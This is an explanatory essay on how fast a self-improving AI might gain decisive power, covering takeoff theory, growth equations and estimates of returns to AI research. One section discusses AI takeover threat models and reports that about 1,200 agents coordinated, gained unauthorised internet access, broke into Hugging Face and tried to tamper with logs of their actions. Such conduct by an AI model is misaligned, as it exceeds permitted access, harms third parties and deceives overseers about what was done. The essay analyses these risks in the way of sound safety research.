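# How quickly a self-improving AI could gain decisive power

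## The claim that a self-improving AI could suddenly take control

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then contributes more to building the next one. Some researchers think this process could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of intellectual work) within years, months or even days. Some of them also think the first superintelligent system, or the people who control it, could then overpower everyone else, including governments and armies, before anyone had time to react.

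The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by statisticians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. AI companies now take it seriously too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They define this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

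The full claim needs five premises:

1. AI can come to do AI research as well as people do it.
2. Each improvement then makes the next one come faster.
3. The acceleration lasts long enough to reach superintelligence quickly.
4. One system or project ends up far ahead of the rest.
5. Being far ahead is enough to overcome all opposition.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and each combination leads to a different forecast. Someone who thinks AI will never match human researchers can still expect it to help them. Progress would then be gradual and limited by human labour, though perhaps much faster than before. Someone who thinks AI can do the research, but that ideas get harder to find as fast as the researchers improve, should expect a burst of progress when automation arrives and a steady or slowing pace afterwards. If progress does accelerate but the acceleration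 ends early, the world would see a few years of rapid advances and reach superintelligence much later or never. Chan and colleagues allow for something like this when they note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

If several projects reach superintelligence quickly and at about the same time, the world would be strange and possibly terrible, but no single system or group would rule it. If one project gets far ahead but its lead is not enough to win, it would become very rich and influential but would still have to bargain. Its rivals would keep their weapons, and experiments, supply chains and regulators would take time however clever the designer is.

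Five premises in a row also make for a lower total than people tend to expect. A reader who gives each one 80 percent, assuming the ones before it, ends at about 33 percent for the whole. (That is the probability of this particular route. AI could also end up in control after a slow takeoff, takeoff being the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It just wouldn't be sudden.)

### From Good to Bostrom

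By 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The standard explanation of how this could happen comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

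Good was hopeful about this. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. In the famous passage, he mentions control only as a condition. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often end just before this condition.

Good left implicit that the step repeats. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than its maker. Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense the process has already begun, but this does not show whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

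Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised the alarm in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and produce still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Such a machine, he wrote, would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also didn't think bans would work, because the economic and military advantage of automation is so large that a country that forbids it only lets someone else get there first. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

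Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first argued from hardware. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, and Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the whole argument, that Yudkowsky later dropped this version. His later argument was about software, and he explained it by comparison with a bond. If an investor never reinvests the interest, earnings grow linearly, as *y = mt*. If the investor reinvests all of it, growth follows *dy/dt = my*, whose solution is the exponential *e^(mt)*. In this analogy, an AI that rewrites its own algorithms is reinvesting, which human researchers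 mostly can't do because their discoveries don't change their brains.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's rise to take weeks or hours and to happen in one place. The economist Robin Hanson debated him on this in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or longer. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) then proposed that each side write down its assumed return on investment in intelligence as a curve that could be tested against history. Most serious work since then has taken up some form of that proposal.

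The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought all five premises together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, sets out his account of the feedback. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. At some "crossover point", the system itself supplies most of the effort. The effort then grows with the system's intelligence, and the rate climbs unless the difficulty grows as fast. Bostrom also argued that one project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale. He called this position a decisive strategic advantage.

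Early critics of the book parted from Bostrom at different premises. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that pouring effort into a technology reliably speeds it up, which is a doubt about the feedback itself. Yoshua Bengio suspected that a wall of growing complexity might stop AI somewhere near human level, and offered whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, as a hint that more machinery need not bring more intelligence. Hanson's objection was to the lone winner: being intelligent means having many good mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it, and no obvious way for one project to outrun the world. Brundage thought the book had left these disputes unsettled. (Bengio is now one of the co-authors of Chan and colleagues, who treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility.)

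### Chalmers's argument, which stops short of control

David Chalmers's version is the most careful of the early ones, and its conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claims that there will be AI, that it will be extended to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will be amplified to AI++ within decades after that. These claims hold only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

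He supports the first step by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it too. He supports the second by observing that people can nearly always improve a program or a learning method once they have it. He grants that a method that merely copied human brains into software would be an exception.

The third step restates Good's argument as an induction. Let *δ* be the ratio by which the first AI+ surpasses its makers. If every system can build a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, capability after *n* further generations is at least *δ^n* times what it was, and a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log *δ* generations. With gains of 10 percent, that is 49 generations. The total time depends on how long each generation takes. At three months each, about the length of some current training runs, 49 generations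 would take twelve years, while at one week each they would take less than a year.

The claim that a self-improving AI could suddenly take control depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence. He acknowledges that it could fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would never pass about 21 percent. Chalmers thinks growing gains are more likely, because small differences between human designers seem to matter enormously (Turing gave us the computer, while the average person has designed nothing comparable). This evidence is rather thin, because Turing's case shows what a better designer can do with a fresh problem, but it is little help in judging how quickly fresh problems run out.

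Chalmers lists the capacity to take over the world among the capacities people care about, along with the capacities to do science and to be happy. He observes that each will explode only to the extent that it rises with the ability to design better machines. A system could in principle keep improving as a programmer and remain a mediocre general or politician. He suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make the explosion "an interesting one", but he leaves the question open, and his argument does not require one system to end up ahead of the others.

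### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. One of them, *speed superintelligence*, does what a human mind does, only much faster. Vinge's example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. One hour for them is about 114 years for the prisoner, who could use that time to think up advice that would also free the prisoner if the jailers followed it.

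A *collective superintelligence* consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing organisation, even if no single one is better than a person's. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, with running costs similar to today's, one leading company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

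A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, because extra speed would not make the dog smarter. A quality superintelligence would be smarter than people in something like the way people are smarter than dogs.

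Running an existing human-level system on more or faster chips can increase its speed and the number of copies, but improving the quality of its thinking requires new discoveries or much larger training runs.

### How companies train and run a model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values. In the first stage, a program has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, many of them mathematics or coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

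Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing one token after another in response to some input. An AI "researcher" is a model run this way with tools that let it write code, start experiments and read the results. Because the weights are a file, the owner can run as many copies as the chips allow. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so with the computation used to train it on ten trillion tokens, a model could generate roughly thirty trillion.

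The field calls this kind of computation *compute*. Training compute is used to make a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. All three can come from the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left for their experiments unless it buys more hardware.

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled without any new chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software gains because a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

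The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score for a model's general ability. Its scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 10 percent higher is not necessarily 10 percent more capable. Progress that is linear on the ECI could also be exponential on another measure. Chalmers made the general point that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails.

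A *time horizon*, which the testing organisation METR popularised, is in more familiar units. METR takes the time that skilled people need for a range of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it works for two hours. The horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

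### Control by an AI and control through one

"Taking control" can mean two different things. In the first, the AI takes control for itself, in pursuit of aims its makers never meant it to have. According to Brundage's summary, Bostrom expects this because high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and staying in existence and gathering resources help to achieve nearly all such goals. Self-improvement adds another danger because, as Ord notes, a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

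AI agents have already acted together outside the limits their operators set, though this fell far short of world domination. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

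In the second case, people use an obedient AI to take control. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states and companies work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A government could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A few people with secret access to a leading system could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, if machines do the work of soldiers and civil servants, anyone trying to seize the state will need far fewer people to cooperate.

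An AI could take control for itself only by escaping or deceiving the people in charge, whereas people could take control through it only if it obeyed them. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would remove the danger of it taking control itself, but the danger from its owners would be as large as before, or larger. The two dangers can also combine, as when a government or company uses an AI to seize power and wrongly believes the system is under its command.

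## What counts as a fast takeoff

People who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast are often timing different things. Bostrom times how long the most capable AI system takes to go from matching an ordinary adult, equipped with the books, computers and other aids of 2014, to being vastly more intelligent than all of humanity put together. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on takeoff, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

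Bostrom ties the length of a takeoff to what people could do while it was happening. If it took decades, governments could train experts and negotiate treaties. If it took months, they would have to rely on the institutions and security systems they already had. If it took hours, the outcome would depend entirely on preparations made beforehand. The length of a takeoff is separate from when it begins, so someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last only a few days.

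In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, while the quickest past doubling in *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano's list of doublings of world output, took 15 years and ended in 1975. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

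A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out roughly what growth rate separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 as large, so the total has roughly doubled since then. Ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling, so the takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people, and total output has grown by only about 50 percent in the four years before, so the takeoff is fast.

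Other definitions measure the time between two milestones in AI capability. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, measures from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His measure starts well before Bostrom's, and it counts the jobs AI could do, whether or not it is already doing them.

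These definitions can classify the same takeoff differently, as a hypothetical example shows. In 2030, AI becomes able to do a fifth of all jobs. Companies adopt it, and world output doubles between January 2031 and December 2034. In March 2036, one laboratory's system reaches human level in all areas, takes over its own development, and is superintelligent three days later. World output then doubles during 2037. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. It is fast by Bostrom's definition, because the system goes from human level to superintelligence in three days. On Davidson's measure it takes six years, twice as long as he forecasts.

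If a law in the same scenario kept AI out of most workplaces until 2037, the four-year doubling would disappear and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test too, even though everything inside the laboratory happened on the same dates.

This dependence on adoption is one reason to be wary of economic definitions. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against them at length, partly on the ground that people could lose the ability to change the outcome well before growth speeds up. Output is also a crude measure of technology. If AI made half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and left the other prices unchanged, the same money would buy about 1.8 times as many baskets, and making those goods ten thousand times cheaper would raise that figure only to about 2.

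Bostrom's definition is more useful for judging whether an AI could take control suddenly, because it measures how long people have to react. Christiano's test matters because, if world output has already doubled in four years, armies, companies and regulators probably have powerful AI of their own, and a system that suddenly pulls ahead would face stronger opponents.

### How often technology jumps

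A fast takeoff can be continuous. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a "soft" takeoff as a continuous build-up of investment and ability, and a "hard" one as a sudden change of phase. These labels mix up speed with continuity. An ability that doubles every day grows continuously, but it grows a thousandfold in ten days. A takeoff could also include a jump and still last decades, for example if a discovery delivered ten years of progress overnight but led to no further advances.

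Jumps do matter for warning, though, because people who extrapolate a trend won't see one coming. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the main attempt to find out how common they are. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of progress for each, and gathered historical data. They compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted and expressed the difference in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years.

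AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large. The researchers also judged, by eye, whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump "robust". They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas:

| | All substantial jumps | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

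Sixty-three separate events produced the 88 jumps, and ten of those events produced all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons caused a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused a jump of roughly 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. But the ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did particle accelerator energy.

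Twelve of 38 trends is a high share, but the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. They found jumps mainly in single features of a product, such as a building's height or a ship's size. Eleven of the 16 trends of that kind had a large jump, compared with none of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. This makes a jump on one AI benchmark more plausible than a jump in general ability.

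Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar from nuclear weapons, although it considers that evidence weak. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that the important change was in energy density rather than cost, since nuclear fuel is about a million times as energy-dense as chemical explosives. That objection seems right if the concern is military power. The count of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Records for the tonnage of British warships contain eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress against the usual linear or exponential trend, but none against a curve that steepens towards infinity.

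The study gives good reason to doubt that AI will leap far above its trend, but it is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff. None of the technologies it covers designed its own successor, and if AI's trend were already very steep, a takeoff would be fast even without a jump.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's case for expecting a fast or moderate takeoff starts from his rule that progress equals effort divided by difficulty:

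*dI/dt = O / R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power (design effort weighted by its quality), and *R* is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement).

To see what follows, the effort needs a formula. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, uses *O = αI + β*, in which *β* is the work people do and *αI* is the work the system does on itself. At the crossover point, where the two are equal, *I = β/α*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, the solution is

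*I(t) = (I₀ + β/α) e^(αt/k) − β/α*

where *I₀* is intelligence at the start. Far below the crossover, people supply nearly all the effort and growth is close to a straight line. Far above it, growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles every *k* ln 2 / *α* years.

Next, suppose that each improvement also makes further improvement easier, so that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, as *R = k/I*. If the system supplies all the effort, then

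*dI/dt = (α/k) I²*, which gives *I(t) = I₀ / (1 − αI₀t/k)*

The denominator reaches zero at *t = k/(αI₀)*. As in Yudkowsky's early hardware argument, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence becomes infinite at that time, which makes this singular growth. The equation must stop being true before then, but the mathematics doesn't show when.

In Benthall's counterexample, recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The system puts more effort into improving itself as it gets smarter, but improvement becomes proportionally more difficult, so its intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, although Benthall claims he never mentions it. Bostrom notes that the easiest improvements run out, but doubts that this will matter much between human level and superintelligence.

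All these cases fit the form *dI/dt = aIⁿ*, where *n* is the growth exponent. The table compares systems that start with the same intelligence and the same growth rate of 69 percent a year, which would double intelligence every year if it stayed constant.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | *n* | Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 0 | linear | 1,441 years |
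| rises with its square root | 0.5 | quadratic | 88 years |
| stays constant | 1 | exponential | 10 years |
| falls very slightly | 1.1 | singular | 7 years |
| falls in inverse proportion | 2 | singular | 17 months |

Speed depends heavily on the exponent, but also on the starting rate. With *n* = 1.1, growth is singular but only slightly faster than the exponential over a thousandfold gain. An exponential that doubled every day would be faster than every case in the table. A forecast of a fast takeoff therefore needs an estimate of the starting rate as well as an argument about the shape of the curve.

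Bostrom thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is probably low around human level. A project could buy much more hardware, the system could read everything on the internet, or one missing insight could arrive when all the other parts were in place. *Superintelligence 6* calls this part of the case weak, because developers would probably have used the cheap hardware and the text already on the way to human level. Developers have since trained models on much of the public internet while the models were still worse than people at many things, which supports this objection. However, developers would still have hardware in reserve, because the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

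The same author doubted that optimization power would rise as much as Bostrom's argument requires. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05 percent of its time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback becomes strong only when a product does most of the labor of making its successor. Outside funding may not raise optimization power enough either. Rich countries' funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, with little visible effect on the technology's progress.

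### Whether anyone can measure the two quantities

Benthall notes that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies Bostrom's neglect of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with his whole argument.

Chalmers's point about rescaling also applies to recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant on one scale of intelligence, it rises on the logarithm of that scale. So "recalcitrance is constant" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale, and nobody has found a natural scale for general intelligence.

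Narrower quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency, do have natural units. Halving the compute needed for a given result is the same gain on any scale. Researchers can calculate recalcitrance by dividing the number of people and experiments that went into the gain by its size, which is essentially how economists estimate returns to research. They still have to guess how much a more efficient model improves the next round of research.

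Benthall examines prediction, a task that any intelligent system needs to perform. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limits of its hardware. It can improve its prior beliefs only by learning from data, which it must get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-improvement through algorithms alone will run into limits. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show how far away they are, and a system could become superhuman long before reaching them. The claim about prior beliefs is also doubtful in practice. AI researchers constantly change how a model generalises from its data, and an AI doing this research would spend much of its time on the same thing.

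### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins with a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The average number of new splittings each one causes is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is for intelligence invested in making more intelligence. If it is well below 1, AI research fizzles. If it is slightly above 1, the economy speeds up over years, roughly as Hanson expects. If it is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, there is an intelligence explosion. Because there were no measurements of self-improving AI, Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution.

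The reactor also shows why the generation time, the length of one round of feedback, matters. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky expects an AI to resemble the faster case, because it can rewrite its code or rent more computers without waiting years for a new chip factory.

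His evidence that *k* is high comes from human ancestry. *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. Brain size also supports a high *k*. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little extra benefit, a more efficient brain design would have let the brain shrink and save energy. Instead it grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

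Yudkowsky concludes that fairly steady pressure from natural selection produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. In Bostrom's terms, constant optimization power gave roughly linear growth, so recalcitrance was roughly constant. If the mind itself supplies the optimization power, and supplies more as it improves, the same recalcitrance gives exponential growth. This is an argument against a fizzle, but it supports an exponent of about 1, and we can't infer from evolution's pace how long an AI's doublings would take. Yudkowsky's case that takeoff would be fast depends almost entirely on his separate claim that reinvestment would be quick.

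Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could mean that each gain took more selection pressure, but he thinks genetics limits how far this can go. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 percent chance and needs about 875 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk much, brain evolution would have stalled. He concedes that this reply has a gap, because if our ancestors strongly preferred clever mates, small gains in intelligence could have led to disproportionately large gains in offspring.

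A harder objection is that humanity's success may come from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. People talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across billions of them, while a chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and moon landings is largely due to culture and is weak evidence about the value of a still better brain. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since we can't copy skills directly from one brain to another as AI systems could. But he also acknowledges that the first 1 percent of sharing could be worth more than the remaining 99. Neither side has much evidence, and the objection considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees.

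A selection effect may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, because nobody is around to notice on planets where it never evolved. Following work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, Yudkowsky argues that extremely unlikely steps should appear at roughly equal intervals over a planet's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain such a step, but one could still have occurred much earlier, before the first mammals.

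Engineering could also have a different difficulty curve from evolution. Yudkowsky expects it to be easier throughout, because engineers can plan a whole design, while in evolution every intermediate form must work. He admits the last stretch to human level, or the stretch beyond it, could still be the hard part for engineers, but considers this an unlikely coincidence. It seems less unlikely beyond human level, where there is no evolutionary record.

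Human science is the most awkward evidence for his view, and he discusses it openly. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He mostly blames institutions, citing bureaucracy, bad funding decisions, and too few places for original people in any one organisation. An AI project could avoid many of these faults. But if scientific problems have become harder, recalcitrance has been rising, and a million AI researchers would face the same rise.

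## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

A million AIs doing AI research would meet harder problems as the field advanced, but each advance would also make them better or more numerous. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in the whole economy. Others have since applied it to farming, medicine, computer chips and AI.

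### The growth model

In the AI version, *A* is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency, and *E* is the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, software quality grows as

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

*(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) E^λ*

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, so if *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some jobs must wait for others to finish. They call this "stepping on toes", and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found the effect fairly strong.

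The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^*β*. The work never gets harder if *β* is 0, while each doubling halves the growth rate if *β* is 1.

As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Progress stays steady only if labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when *λ* times the growth rate of *E* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

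*r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)*

This ratio, *r*, measures the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2, each doubling of labour eventually doubles software quality twice. Researchers can try to estimate *r* from historical data because it is a ratio of two growth rates.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to software quality, *E = kA*, and the equation becomes

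*dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)*, where *c = k^λ*

Each doubling of *A* still makes the remaining problems harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^*β*. But it also doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*. Together, these multiply the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. The growth exponent is *n* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

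If *g₀* is the growth rate at the moment of full automation, the solution is

*A(t) = A₀ [1 − (λ−β) g₀ t]^(−1/(λ−β))*

except when *λ* equals *β*, where growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at *t* = 1/((*λ*−*β*) *g₀*), so growth is singular. When *r* is below 1, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows what happens if *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

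| *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 11 days | 17 months |

Even with an *r* of 0.7, software improves a thousandfold in eleven years with no new chips and no human researchers. If the original pace had continued, that would have taken less than four years.

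### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues' estimate that a leading company could run millions of AI researchers comes from a simple division. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity for running models on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing gives

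10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or about 20 million researchers. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much compute for a day's work as today's AI does. If it needed a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its inference compute this way, leaving none for customers. Even after large deductions, the result is far larger than the company's human research staff.

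The AI workforce would also grow quickly without new chips. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If software improvements alone kept up those rates, the number of AI researchers would grow a hundredfold in about eight months to two years. Growth from software alone would be slower, because some of the past price decline came from cheaper hardware. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow that much.

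But putting these numbers straight into the growth model gives absurd results. Suppose a company with 4,000 researchers adds 20 million AI researchers overnight, raising its labour 5,000-fold. If *λ* is 0.4, the default in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the pace of progress rises about 30-fold. If *λ* is 1.4, it rises about 150,000-fold, and a year's worth of progress takes three and a half minutes. Nobody could run a useful experiment in that time. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it is least trustworthy when the workforce jumps.

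Modellers therefore often treat the initial jump as a separate quantity, as in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation of this feedback. Even if *r* is below 1, the jump can cause a short intelligence explosion followed by a slowdown. Suppose automation makes progress ten times faster at once, and *r* is 0.7, as in the table's first row. In about 14 months, the company would make as much progress as it would have made in almost four years at the old pace. By then, its pace would have fallen to 1.25 times the old one.

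### Estimates of r

The most direct estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied three subfields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each one, they took an existing estimate of how fast software had improved and compared it with growth in research labour. They measured labour by the number of papers published each year in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors.)

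The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that, given the data and the model, the true value has a 90 percent chance of falling in that range. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with both acceleration and fading.

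The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, because they are calculated as if the model and the data were correct. The number of papers is a poor measure of labour in an industry where many researchers train models and publish little. Ideas also move between fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", a way of passing information around a layer of the network, which were largely inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but a count of all AI papers would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

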